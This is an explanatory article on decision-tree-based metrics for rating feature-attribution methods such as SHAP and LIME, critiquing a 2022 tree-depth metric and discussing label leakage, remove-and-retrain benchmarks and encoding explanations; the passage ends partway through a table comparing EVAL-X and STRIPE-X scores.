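# Decision-tree-based metrics for rating AI explanation methods: when their rankings can be trusted

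## Explanation methods and the three ways decision trees are used to rate them

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model produced a given output. Neural networks and large ensembles often predict well, but they have too many interacting parts for anyone to find the reason for an output by inspecting them. People call such models black boxes and apply a separate explanation method after training. One common kind, feature attribution, scores each input feature for its part in one prediction. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known attribution methods, can give different scores for the same prediction, so users need a way to decide which to rely on.

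Some metrics for rating explanation methods use decision trees, which are models simple enough to draw on a page. A researcher trains a tree and treats its depth, accuracy or structure as evidence about the explanation. The strength of that evidence depends on the tree's training data and prediction target.

### One prediction, two sets of scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a model that predicts flu. For one patient, sneezing and a headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the explained model (the model whose predictions the method is meant to explain) gives an average flu probability of 0.30 over all patients. The average is 0.50 among those who sneeze, 0.40 among those with a headache, and 0.90 among those with both. The absence of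 fatigue lowers each of these figures by 0.10, so the model's output for this patient is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, explains the distance from 0.30 to 0.80. It reveals the patient's features one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. If sneezing comes before the headache, sneezing adds 0.20 and the headache 0.40. In the reverse order the headache adds 0.10 and sneezing 0.50. Neither order is the right one, so SHAP averages over all of them, which gives sneezing 0.35 and the headache 0.25. The absence of fatigue contributes −0.10 in every order. In general, with $M$ features in a set $F$, the score of feature $i$ is its Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory:

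$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The scores sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two further conditions: a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The exact sum runs over every subset of features, so in practice software approximates it, often by assuming that the features are independent.

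LIME takes another route. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching some of its features off, asks the explained model for its output on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Formally, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

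where $f$ is the explained model, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros marking which features are on in the copy $z$, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, usually by capping the number of features. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores.

With three symptoms there are only eight possible copies, so LIME can use each of them once. Suppose that every symptom switched off divides a copy's weight by three, and that the model's outputs are the averages given above. The two methods then work from exactly the same eight outputs and still part ways:

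| | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.300 | 0.131 |
| Sneezing | 0.350 | 0.425 |
| Headache | 0.250 | 0.325 |
| No fatigue | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| Total | 0.800 | 0.781 |

Sneezing and headache reinforce each other in this model. LIME gives most weight to copies close to the patient. In those copies, when one symptom is removed the other is usually still present, so LIME credits each symptom with more of the joint effect. Its total also differs slightly from the model's output. The difference can be much larger. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, reports a case where the explained model's output was 0.30 and LIME's linear model gave 0.47. Lundberg and Lee trace the problem to LIME's weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, and derive a different weighting under which the same kind of regression returns Shapley values.

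### How a decision tree grows

A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. The Python library scikit-learn grows these trees from the top down, as its *Decision Trees* documentation describes. All training cases start at the root. The algorithm tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups as pure as possible. A group is pure if all its cases have the same class. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. A group that it does not split further is a leaf, which predicts the most common class among its cases.

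Two formulas for impurity are standard. If $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ in a group, then

$$\text{Gini}=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k),\qquad \text{entropy}=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Gini impurity and entropy are both zero for a pure group and largest for an even mix. The algorithm scores a split by the impurity of the two groups, each weighted by its share of the cases. If five of ten patients have flu, the Gini impurity at the root is 0.5. A question that puts four flu patients on one side, and the fifth with the five healthy patients on the other, leaves one pure group and one with an impurity of 0.278. The weighted impurity is 0.6 × 0.278, or about 0.167. With entropy in base 2, the same split reduces the impurity from 1 to about 0.39. If one more question isolates the remaining flu patient, the tree is finished, with two levels below the root and so a total depth of two.

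Growth can also stop early if the user sets a maximum depth or a minimum number of cases per group. Pruning removes branches after the tree has grown. In cost-complexity pruning, the user picks a penalty $\alpha$, and the algorithm keeps the subtree with the lowest value of $R(T)+\alpha L(T)$, where $R(T)$ is the impurity or error that remains in the leaves and $L(T)$ is the number of leaves. A larger $\alpha$ gives a smaller tree from the same data.

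Two more facts from scikit-learn's documentation matter when interpreting a tree's depth. The algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best split at each step without looking ahead, so it may miss a shorter tree that would work equally well. Small variations in the data can also produce a completely different tree.

### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness and complexity

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model predicts the true label. Fidelity is the share of cases in which a second, simpler model gives the same output as the explained model, whether or not that output is right. A simple model that copies every output of a poor classifier, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity but poor accuracy.

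An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what the model used to reach its output. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that replaced "Posting" with sensible religious words would have pleased readers more but been less faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues use "local fidelity" to mean that an explanation matches the model's behaviour near one input, while other authors use "fidelity" for faithfulness in general.

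The complexity of an explanation is its size, measured by the number of features it lists or, if it is a tree, by its depth. Ribeiro and colleagues define their penalty $\Omega$ as a measure of complexity "as opposed to interpretability" and give tree depth as an example. They were right to separate the two, since anyone can compute a tree's depth, but how interpretable the tree is depends on the reader.

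### Why researchers fall back on proxies

An explanation of a black box can't be rated by comparing it with the correct explanation, because nobody has the correct one.

Running several methods and trusting whatever they agree on does not help either. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. By conflict they meant different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs. Because 24 thought that raw values from different methods could not be compared, the gap between 0.350 and 0.425 in the table above would not have troubled them.

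The 25 interviewees are a small sample, and all worked for American technology and finance companies, but the paper's experiments do not depend on them. Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods to models trained on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with twenty features and severe on news text. But on images cut into patches, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90. When the team showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

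Explanation methods can still give conflicting results. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared how stable the explanations for three chest X-ray classifiers remained during training. One attribution method ranked InceptionV3 above DenseNet201, with overlap scores of 0.777 and 0.699. A second method reversed the order, with scores of 0.643 and 0.690. Elangovan and Ting also note that more than 35 evaluation measures are in common use and that none provides a universal ground truth.

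*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of evaluating explanations into three levels that the field still uses. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real task with the help of the explanation. For example, doctors make diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task, such as picking the better of two explanations or using an explanation to predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Instead, the researcher computes a proxy metric, a quantity that stands in for the quality of the explanation.

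The third level is attractive because studies with people take time, money and ethics approval. But according to Doshi-Velez and Kim, a proxy fits best once someone has validated the type of model with human subjects. Tree depth is a standard example. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* states that if end users are known to understand decision trees, depth can serve as the proxy, and shorter trees score better. The proxy's validity depends mostly on this condition, which is easy to overlook when the tree is used at a different point in the procedure.

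### Three places to put the tree

Researchers have put the tree in three different places, and the same word "tree" hides how little the resulting metrics have in common.

| | Inputs | Target | What the researcher reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-trained tree | Attribution scores | Class label | Depth, sometimes accuracy |
| Surrogate tree | Original features | Output of the explained model | Fidelity, and which features sit near the root |
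| Reference tree | Original features | True label or value | The tree's own splits, as the known correct explanation |

*A quantitative evaluation of explainable AI methods* (Ahmed and Alpkoçak, 2022) uses the score-trained tree to compare SHAP with LIME. In the flu example, each patient would become a row of scores (0.35, 0.25, −0.10 under SHAP), and the tree would learn to predict the disease from such rows. The paper treats the tree's depth as a measure of the explanation method's complexity and rates the method with the shallower tree as better. This relies on the long inference that scores explain well if an algorithm can use them to separate the classes in few questions. Evidence that people understand shallow trees does not support this inference, because the user of SHAP or LIME sees the scores but not the tree. A tree trained on SHAP scores may also be shallow only because the scores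 add up to the model's output minus a constant, and so contain information about the model's prediction.

A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained to reproduce the explained model's outputs instead of the true labels. Its fidelity is supposed to measure how well it can stand in for the model. Hall also treats features that appear high up and often in the tree as important to the model, so the tree can be used to check importance scores obtained in other ways. In his test on simulated data with four features that mattered and eight that were noise, the four appeared prominently in the tree. That is one favourable case, and Hall warns that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate represents the model, so he wants error measures reported every time. Judging importance from the tree assumes that a tree whose outputs match the model's also relies on the same features, which can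 be false when features are correlated. If sneezing and a runny nose always occur together, a tree that uses runny nose will give the same output for every patient as a model that uses only sneezing.

A reference tree is itself the model being explained, so there is no second model to train. It is chosen because anyone can see how it works. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024), which uses "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, uses such a tree to test the metrics themselves. It feeds the true explanations of a regression tree to four faithfulness metrics; a sound metric should give them a perfect score. The same set-up can rate attribution methods by checking whether they recover the features the tree used. This is the most reliable of the three uses because it makes a direct comparison with something known. However, a tree's structure describes the whole model rather than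 one prediction, so the researchers had to write a new algorithm to extract explanations for single inputs. Applying the results more widely also means assuming that what holds for trees holds for the black boxes people care about. The study gives a reason to doubt this, because the tree's explanations looked odd beside the usual ones for image networks. The researchers attribute the difference to trees detecting global patterns while convolutional networks detect local ones.

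## Building the metric: a tree trained on SHAP and LIME scores

Ahmed and Alpkoçak asked whether the depth of a tree trained on an explanation method's scores can be used to choose the right method for a given problem. They compared a tree trained on SHAP scores with one trained on LIME scores, using the same network and medical texts for both. They believe they were the first to use a property of a second model as a proxy for an explanation method's complexity.

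Using tree depth to rate explanations may well be new, but researchers had already rated explanations by a second model's accuracy. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) turned each document into a vector built from the relevance of its words, then measured how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could recover the document's class from that vector. This kind of classifier gives a document the most common class among the K documents closest to it. The paper used the highest accuracy over all values of K as an index of "explanatory power". Ahmed and Alpkoçak's metric uses a decision tree instead of a nearest-neighbour classifier, and measures the tree's depth as well as its accuracy.

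### From abstracts to rows of scores

The texts come from OHSUMED, a collection of abstracts from the medical database MEDLINE. Ahmed and Alpkoçak use 6,900 of them, each labeled with one of 23 classes, which they describe as cardiovascular diseases. Each class has between 232 and 368 abstracts, so always guessing the largest class would be right about 5% of the time. The abstracts average 180 words.

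Giving each abstract one label is a simplification. The download page *Text Categorization Corpora* offers a set of 13,929 OHSUMED abstracts in 23 categories, and Cometa's *ohsumed* page lists an average of 1.66 labels per abstract for a set of the same size. For *Classification of Biomedical Texts for Cardiovascular Diseases with Deep Neural Network*, Ahmed, Dilmaç and Alpkocak (2020) removed the abstracts with more than one class, which left 7,512. The 2022 study does not explain how it arrived at 6,900 abstracts or whether it also removed those with more than one class. If it did not, some texts could appear under two classes, and no classifier could label both copies correctly.

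The model being explained is a small feedforward network with one hidden layer and 23 outputs, one probability per class. It trains on 80% of the abstracts for 15 epochs (passes through the data) and reaches an accuracy of 49.8%. The collection is hard to classify. A more elaborate network, the best that Ahmed and colleagues built for their similar subset, reached 49.4%.

SHAP or LIME then computes a score for every word in every abstract. The researchers discard the words and keep the scores, so each abstract becomes a row of numbers with a class label. They train a decision tree to predict the label from these numbers.

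Ahmed and Alpkoçak do not report two choices that anyone repeating this step would have to make. The first is which class's score to use for each word. The network has 23 outputs, and a word can affect them differently. For example, "insulin" might add 0.30 to the probability of one disease and subtract 0.05 from that of another. Each word therefore has 23 possible scores, but the table holds only one. The researchers could have used the score for the predicted class, for one fixed class, or for the true class, which would let the label into the tree's inputs.

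The other gap is what each column stands for when the data is text. In the flu example, the first column always held the score for sneezing. With text, a column might stand for a word in the vocabulary, so that the tree can test how much "insulin" counted. It might instead stand for a position in the abstract or a place in the ranking of scores, in which case column seven holds the score for a different word in each abstract. Ahmed and Alpkoçak set the maximum number of features at 500 because, they write, a document can have no more. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the columns are positions or ranks within each document.

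### Three measures from one tree

Total depth, which the paper abbreviates to TDT, is the number of levels below the root. Average weighted class depth, or AWCD, takes account of where the documents end up:

$$\text{AWCD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell} L_\ell\, n_\ell$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, the sum runs over the leaves, $L_\ell$ is the level of leaf $\ell$ and $n_\ell$ is the number of documents in it. AWCD is therefore the average number of splits a document passes through to reach its leaf.

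Ahmed and Alpkoçak illustrate both with a tree for four documents, each from a different class. The first question separates the document of class C13, which lands in a leaf at level one. The second separates C06 at level two, and the third splits C19 from C22 at level three. Total depth is 3, and

$$\text{AWCD}=\frac{(1\times1)+(2\times1)+(3\times1)+(3\times1)}{4}=\frac{9}{4}=2.25$$

They refer to one leaf per class, which is correct here because each class has a single document. In a tree for thousands of abstracts, one class can occupy many leaves, and the sum has to cover all of them.

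The weights make AWCD sensitive to the mix of classes. If seven documents of class C13 reached the first leaf instead of one, $N$ would be ten and AWCD would fall to 15/10 = 1.5, although the tree's shape and total depth would not change.

The example also shows how loosely depth can be tied to the scores. The tree in it records Gini impurity at each node. With four documents from four classes, Gini impurity gives no reason to prefer a split of one against three to a split of two against two, since the weighted impurity is 0.5 either way. Two rounds of even splits would produce a total depth of 2 and an AWCD of 2. If the scores permit both, the same four explanations can lead to either tree. (Entropy would favour the even split.)

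The third measure is the tree's accuracy (ACUDT). A good explanation method is supposed to give low depth and high accuracy. These aims can conflict, because the shallowest possible tree has a single question and can predict at most two of the 23 classes. Ahmed and Alpkoçak offer no rule for weighing depth against accuracy, but they did not need one because SHAP did better on all three measures.

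### Large gap in accuracy, small gap in depth

One set of experiments used 100 abstracts, 500, the roughly 1,400 in the network's test set, and all 6,900. Accuracy and both depth measures rose with the number of abstracts for SHAP and LIME. Another set varied the number of top-scoring features per abstract from 20 to 500. With more features, accuracy rose and average depth fell.

On the full set with 500 features, the tree trained on SHAP scores was 92% accurate, and the tree trained on LIME scores was 55% accurate. With 200 features, the accuracies were 92% and 54%. The similar results make sense if the researchers chose the top features separately for each abstract, because an average abstract has only about 180 words and neither limit would exclude any of them.

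The difference in depth was far smaller. At 500 features the trees were about three levels apart, which Ahmed and Alpkoçak call "not significant". They report no statistical test, so they probably just mean small. They also write that they are not trying to prove one method superior, but their abstract concludes that SHAP outperforms LIME "and is thus less complex". That conclusion depends on the depth measures, on which the two methods barely differ.

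They give exact depths for one series only, with 100 abstracts, and do not state whether the scores came from SHAP or LIME:

| Top features kept | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total depth | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Average weighted class depth | 9.75 | 8.61 | 8.51 | 8.14 |

Total depth stays at 22, one less than the number of classes, while the average falls by 1.61 levels. Ahmed and Alpkoçak conclude that AWCD is the more specific measure because it can change even when the tree's deepest branch stays the same length. This does make AWCD more sensitive, but nothing in the series shows that the explanations became easier to understand between 20 and 50 features, where most of the fall occurs.

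The tree's 92% accuracy is harder to explain. It is far above the accuracy of the network whose outputs the scores explain, and even further above what trees usually achieve on this kind of text. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a decision tree on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words), its accuracy was 12.4%. The comparison is rough because they used a different selection of abstracts and default settings, but the 2022 study has no baseline of its own in which a tree classifies the abstracts without SHAP or LIME scores. Ahmed and Alpkoçak caution that the tree's figure is an "XAI accuracy" and should not be compared with the network's. The tree indeed can't replace the network, since it can classify a new abstract only after the network and SHAP have processed it. But this doesn't explain why the scores carry so much information about the class, and label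 leakage is the obvious possible explanation.

The paper describes an 80/20 split for the network but none for the tree, so it is unclear which abstracts the tree was tested on. Ahmed and Alpkoçak say that they grow a full tree, which would classify its training abstracts perfectly unless some with different labels had identical scores. Accuracies of 92% and 55% don't fit that, so they probably either tested the tree on abstracts outside its training set or stopped its growth early.

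Abstracts that were new to the tree may still have been used to train the network, since the full set of 6,900 includes the network's training abstracts. A network can memorise the texts it trains on. The baseline network of Ahmed and colleagues classified 96.2% of its training abstracts correctly, but 45.4% of the others.

### The network's rise from 49.8% to 92.1%

Ahmed and Alpkoçak also retrained the network on only the features with the highest SHAP scores. Its accuracy rose from 49.8% to 92.1%, which they present as a by-product of the metric. This second 92% figure is unrelated to the tree's accuracy, though the two are easy to confuse.

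They measured the new accuracies by ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. The percentages were:

| Length of training | 100 features | 200 features | 300 features | 400 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 epochs | 62.42 | 64.83 | 56.36 | 56.02 |
| 20 epochs | 79.71 | 79.56 | 77.02 | 76.40 |
| 30 epochs | 91.48 | 92.10 | 91.63 | 91.13 |

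The original network was trained for 15 epochs. With 200 features and the same 15 epochs, accuracy is 64.83%, and the other 27 points appear only when training doubles to 30 epochs. At 30 epochs, all four results are within one point of each other. The study does not include a run with every feature and 30 epochs, which would show how much feature selection contributes. It also switches from a single split to cross-validation, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

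Their feature selection is also a problem. They selected features using the SHAP scores of every abstract and do not mention repeating the selection inside each fold, so the abstracts used for testing may have influenced the inputs. If they selected words separately for each abstract, as their description suggests, keeping the top 200 would leave an average abstract whole, and it is difficult to see what noise the selection removed.

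The 92.1%, whatever its cause, is not evidence for the tree-based metric, because Ahmed and Alpkoçak selected the features directly from SHAP scores. They got the idea from the tree's accuracy but did not use the tree in the procedure.

### The case for the metric, and its conceded weakness

Ahmed and Alpkoçak defend the metric mainly on the grounds that it demands little of the researcher. It needs no participants, who take up time and may favour an explanation because it pleases them or they like the chart. It requires only feature scores and labels, so it can compare any attribution methods that produce such scores. A person can also follow the tree by eye and trace where its depth came from. They add that other researchers also prefer SHAP to LIME, but this argument depends on what those researchers measured.

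Much of this is true. Once the scores exist, software can train a tree on a few thousand rows with little computing and without anyone supervising it. But the metric is "objective" only in the sense that no person judges the explanations. The researcher still chooses the number of abstracts, the number of features and the rules for growing the tree, and the first two choices alone changed the tree depths in this study.

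Ahmed and Alpkoçak also overstate their metric's advantage over rival metrics, several of which they label "manual and subjective". A program can compute one of these, the switching point, which they describe as the number of features that must be removed before the model changes its classification.

They also hope the metric will ease the disagreement problem that Krishna and colleagues described. When SHAP and LIME conflict, the researcher can choose the one with the shallower tree. This settles the conflict, but so would any rule that gives each method a score. To show that the metric favours the more faithful method, they needed to test a case where the correct explanation was known, and they did not.

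They concede one weakness, overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that do not hold for new cases. They describe it as a side effect of increasing the number of samples, but more data usually makes overfitting less severe. An unpruned tree does tend to get larger with more data, and therefore deeper, and the metric uses depth as its measure of complexity. Comparing the tree's accuracy on training abstracts with its accuracy on new ones would have shown how far it overfitted, but they report only one accuracy per setting.

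They also don't mention repeated runs. LIME generates its altered copies at random, and trees are sensitive to small changes in the data, so a second run could give different depths. Without repeats, we can't tell whether a gap of three levels is larger than the variation between two runs of the same method. Repeating such an experiment is feasible. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* reported a standard deviation over several data splits, which was about half a percentage point of accuracy for one explanation method.

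The paper names a GitHub repository for its full code, which is the natural place to look for which class the scores refer to, what the columns mean and how the tree was set up. Searches by title, author and method found no replication or later study that uses the metric, but they did not include a citation index.

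## Testing whether the tree's accuracy comes from leaked labels

Suppose the class label is a coin flip, and each case has two features unrelated to the coin. On average, no model will be right about more than half of new cases. A fake explainer with access to the labels could give feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0 for heads, and the reverse for tails. A tree trained on these scores could then reach 100% accuracy at a depth of 1 by splitting on whether feature 1's score is above 0.5. This is the best result the metric can give for two classes, but the scores contain no information about how the model works because the fake explainer never used it.

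This is label leakage, because the explanation gives the tree information about the class that the features don't contain. If the fake explainer uses the model's predicted class instead of the true label, the tree can recover every prediction, but it is right about the coin only half the time, like the model. A tree that is much more accurate than the explained model is therefore a warning sign. The tree that Ahmed and Alpkoçak trained on SHAP scores was 92% accurate, while their network was 49.8% accurate.

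### How SHAP and LIME scores can leak the label

A researcher using SHAP or LIME has to choose which class to explain, although neither method looks up the label. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls a method class-dependent if its scores for the same input can change with the chosen class. SHAP, LIME and most other widely used methods are class-dependent.

The patient in the flu example had SHAP scores of 0.35, 0.25 and −0.10 for the class "flu". The probability of not having flu is one minus the probability of having it, so the scores for "no flu" are the same numbers with their signs reversed. Suppose two patients have identical symptoms but only one has flu, so no model can tell them apart by their symptoms. But if the researcher computes the scores for each patient's true class, a tree can separate them by checking whether the score for sneezing is positive.

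Jethani and colleagues prove that this kind of leakage can also affect tests that use only the highest-scoring features. Let $F(y\mid x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ given the input $x$, and let $x_{\text{top}_n}$ be the $n$% of features with the highest scores. When a class-dependent method scores the true class, it is possible that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y\mid x_{\text{top}_n(e(x,y))})\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[\log F(y\mid x)\big]$$

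The left side measures how well the selected features predict the label, and the right side measures how well all the features predict it. A perfect predictor can't get worse on average when given more features, so the inequality means that the selection itself carries information about the label. The lemma shows that this happens for some methods and data, but not that SHAP leaks on every dataset.

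The leak arises because features that count against the true label get low scores and drop out. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital note containing the words "denies chest pain". The patient's chance of readmission might be 55% given the whole note. If the explanation omits "denies", it might look like 80%. (They made up both figures for the illustration.)

By a second lemma, the inequality cannot hold for any data if the method computes its scores from the input alone. Scoring the predicted class meets this condition because the input determines the prediction. But this guarantee covers only the average. According to a third lemma, some methods that score the predicted class make it look more likely for particular inputs than all the features together do. For example, a doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes could miss the evidence against the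 prediction.

Jethani and colleagues then tested seven class-dependent methods, including SHAP and LIME, on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge summaries. For each method, they passed the top-scoring features to a separate evaluation model and measured the probability it gave to the true label. When the methods scored features for the true class, many of them selected features that led to a higher probability than the full set did, on all three datasets.

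An imperfect evaluation model could produce the same pattern if it handled small selections better than complete inputs. To check this, they ran two versions of SHAP that don't depend on a chosen class and so can't leak on average. The features these versions selected sometimes gave higher accuracy than the full set too, but by a smaller margin than those selected by the class-dependent methods. The difference suggests that leakage caused most of the class-dependent methods' accuracy gain over the full set.

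They also compared the methods with scores for the predicted class, averaging the log-probability of the true label over selections of every size:

| Data | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.097 | −0.095 |
| Retinal images | −1.598 | −1.594 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.615 | −0.614 |

Values closer to zero are better. The 95% confidence intervals of SHAP and LIME overlap on every dataset, whereas Ahmed and Alpkoçak's trees trained on the two methods' scores differed in accuracy by 37 points. The data and metrics differ, so the overlap doesn't refute their result, but it provides no evidence that SHAP generally picks out much more predictive features than LIME.

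These experiments used selected features, while a score-trained tree uses the scores themselves. The scores leak at least as much about the label as the selection does, because the selection is computed from them. They also include signs and sizes, which a list of top features leaves out. The tree may not use all this information, since it grows greedily from limited data.

### A tree at 92% and a network at 49.8%

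The simplest explanation for the gap would be leakage through true-class scores. If Ahmed and Alpkoçak computed word scores for each abstract's true class, words supporting that class would score high even when the network had chosen another class. The tree could then correctly classify many abstracts that the network got wrong. The paper doesn't specify which class the scores were computed for, so this remains a possibility.

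A tree that only reproduced the network's predictions could come close to 92% accuracy without any misuse of the labels, because the network had trained on 80% of the abstracts and may have memorised them. If the network classified 96.2% of these correctly, like the similar network of Ahmed and colleagues, its accuracy over all 6,900 would be 0.8 × 96.2 + 0.2 × 49.8, or about 87%. With perfect memorisation, it would be about 90%.

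The guarantee for predicted-class scores doesn't cover abstracts the network was trained on. It assumes that the label can affect the scores only through the input, but a training abstract's label has already shaped the network's weights, which also affect the scores. The tree was less accurate on the network's test set than on the full set. Memorisation would cause such a drop, but so would growing the tree from a fifth as many abstracts.

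Both explanations work best if each column of the tree's input stands for a word. If the columns are positions or ranks, a high score is little indication of which class it supports, and the 92% is hard to explain.

The tree's accuracy probably doesn't come from testing it on abstracts it had trained on, because a fully grown tree tested that way would score far above the LIME tree's 55%. This explanation is possible only if Ahmed and Alpkoçak tested the two trees differently or stopped growing the LIME tree early.

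When a model's accuracy rises after it receives fewer features, the improvement may be real or may come from leaked labels. A real improvement is possible because ordinary networks are imperfect predictors and can do better without distracting inputs. SHAP may be helping the tree in the same way, by finding the informative words and removing noise. The retrained network's 92.1% accuracy seems to support this explanation, but the selection behind that figure may have removed very little.

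The published details indicate, though not with complete certainty, that the tree wasn't tested on its own training data. They don't rule out the other explanations for its accuracy. Memorisation probably contributed, because the network had trained on most of the abstracts. True-class scores could explain the whole gap. Good feature selection is the least convincing remaining explanation, but a rerun on new abstracts with predicted-class scores could still support it.

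### Leakage through the pattern of missing features

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a well-known 2019 benchmark for image explanations, also retrains a model on altered inputs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) describes the procedure. The researcher trains a classifier, then uses the explanation method to score the pixels of every training and test image for the classifier's predicted class. The researcher next deletes a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, trains a new classifier on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy falls steeply, the explanation method gets a good rating, since the deleted pixels must have been important.

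ROAR retrains the classifier because the original was not trained on images full of holes, so a fall in its accuracy might only reflect how unusual those images are. But the new classifier can learn from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that identifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation method marks the object, and the software deletes it. The new classifier can then give the correct answer by checking which side has the hole. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the good method a poor rating.

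Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

Here $C$ is the class, $x'$ is the altered image, and $M$ is the mask, which records which pixels are missing. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The three terms on the right are the information in the remaining pixels, the information in the mask, and the information the mask would add to the altered image. ROAR is meant to measure only the first. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contribute nothing, and the mask contributes one bit, which is enough to decide between two equally likely classes. The mask would add nothing to the altered image, because the hole is already visible there. The total is one bit, so the new classifier can be right every time.

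This leakage makes a method look worse in ROAR but better in tests where high accuracy counts in its favour, such as the score-trained tree and any test that retrains on only the top features.

Rong and colleagues proposed a variant called ROAD (remove and debias), which fills the holes with values chosen to make the mask hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. A score-trained tree has no equivalent of the filling step, because the scores are its only input and there is no image to hide them in.

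Song and colleagues found a weakness in both ROAR and ROAD by blurring the scores before choosing which pixels to delete. Blurring uses neither the image nor the model, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. The comparisons covered three image datasets, nine sets of scores and three deletion rates.

They traced the effect to the shape of the deleted area, using two controls that ignore the model. On a dataset of bird photographs, deleting half the pixels at random left the retrained classifier 71% accurate, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate. Under ROAR, the random rectangle would score as a far better explanation than the random pixels. A control is therefore informative only if it matches the real explanation in everything except content.

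### An evaluator trained on random masks

Some explanation methods learn to signal the prediction without being designed to. L2X, for example, trains one network to select features and another to predict the label from the selection. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) limited L2X to one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and it still classified 96% of the digits correctly. One pixel can't show which digit it came from, so the first network had recognised the digit and used the pixel's position to encode the answer.

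A model retrained for ROAR can learn the same code. An alternative, EVAL-X, trains one evaluator on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the input. These random masks carry no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn a code from them. The researcher then uses this evaluator to test how well the features selected by each explanation method predict the label.

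Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, made the problem precise. An explanation encodes if the choice of features reveals something about the label beyond what the values of those features reveal. In symbols, let $x_v$ be the features in a selection $v$, let $a$ be their values, and let $E_v$ be 1 when the method selects exactly $v$. The explanation encodes if

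$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a$$

for some selections that occur with positive probability. This differs from label leakage, which concerns methods with access to the true label. L2X encodes although it uses only the image to explain a new case.

Puli and colleagues use an example with three coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each showing 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with 90% probability. If $c$ is 0, the label equals $b$ with 90% probability. Suppose an explanation selects $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. It never selects $c$, but its selection reveals the value of $c$, so the explanation encodes. ROAR gives it the best possible score, because once the selected coin is removed, the other two are useless for predicting the label.

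EVAL-X does better but doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator receives $a$ alone, it correctly gives a 70% probability that the label matches. The average log-probabilities for four explanations work out as follows:

| Selected coins | Encodes | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the coin that matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that matters | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
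| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

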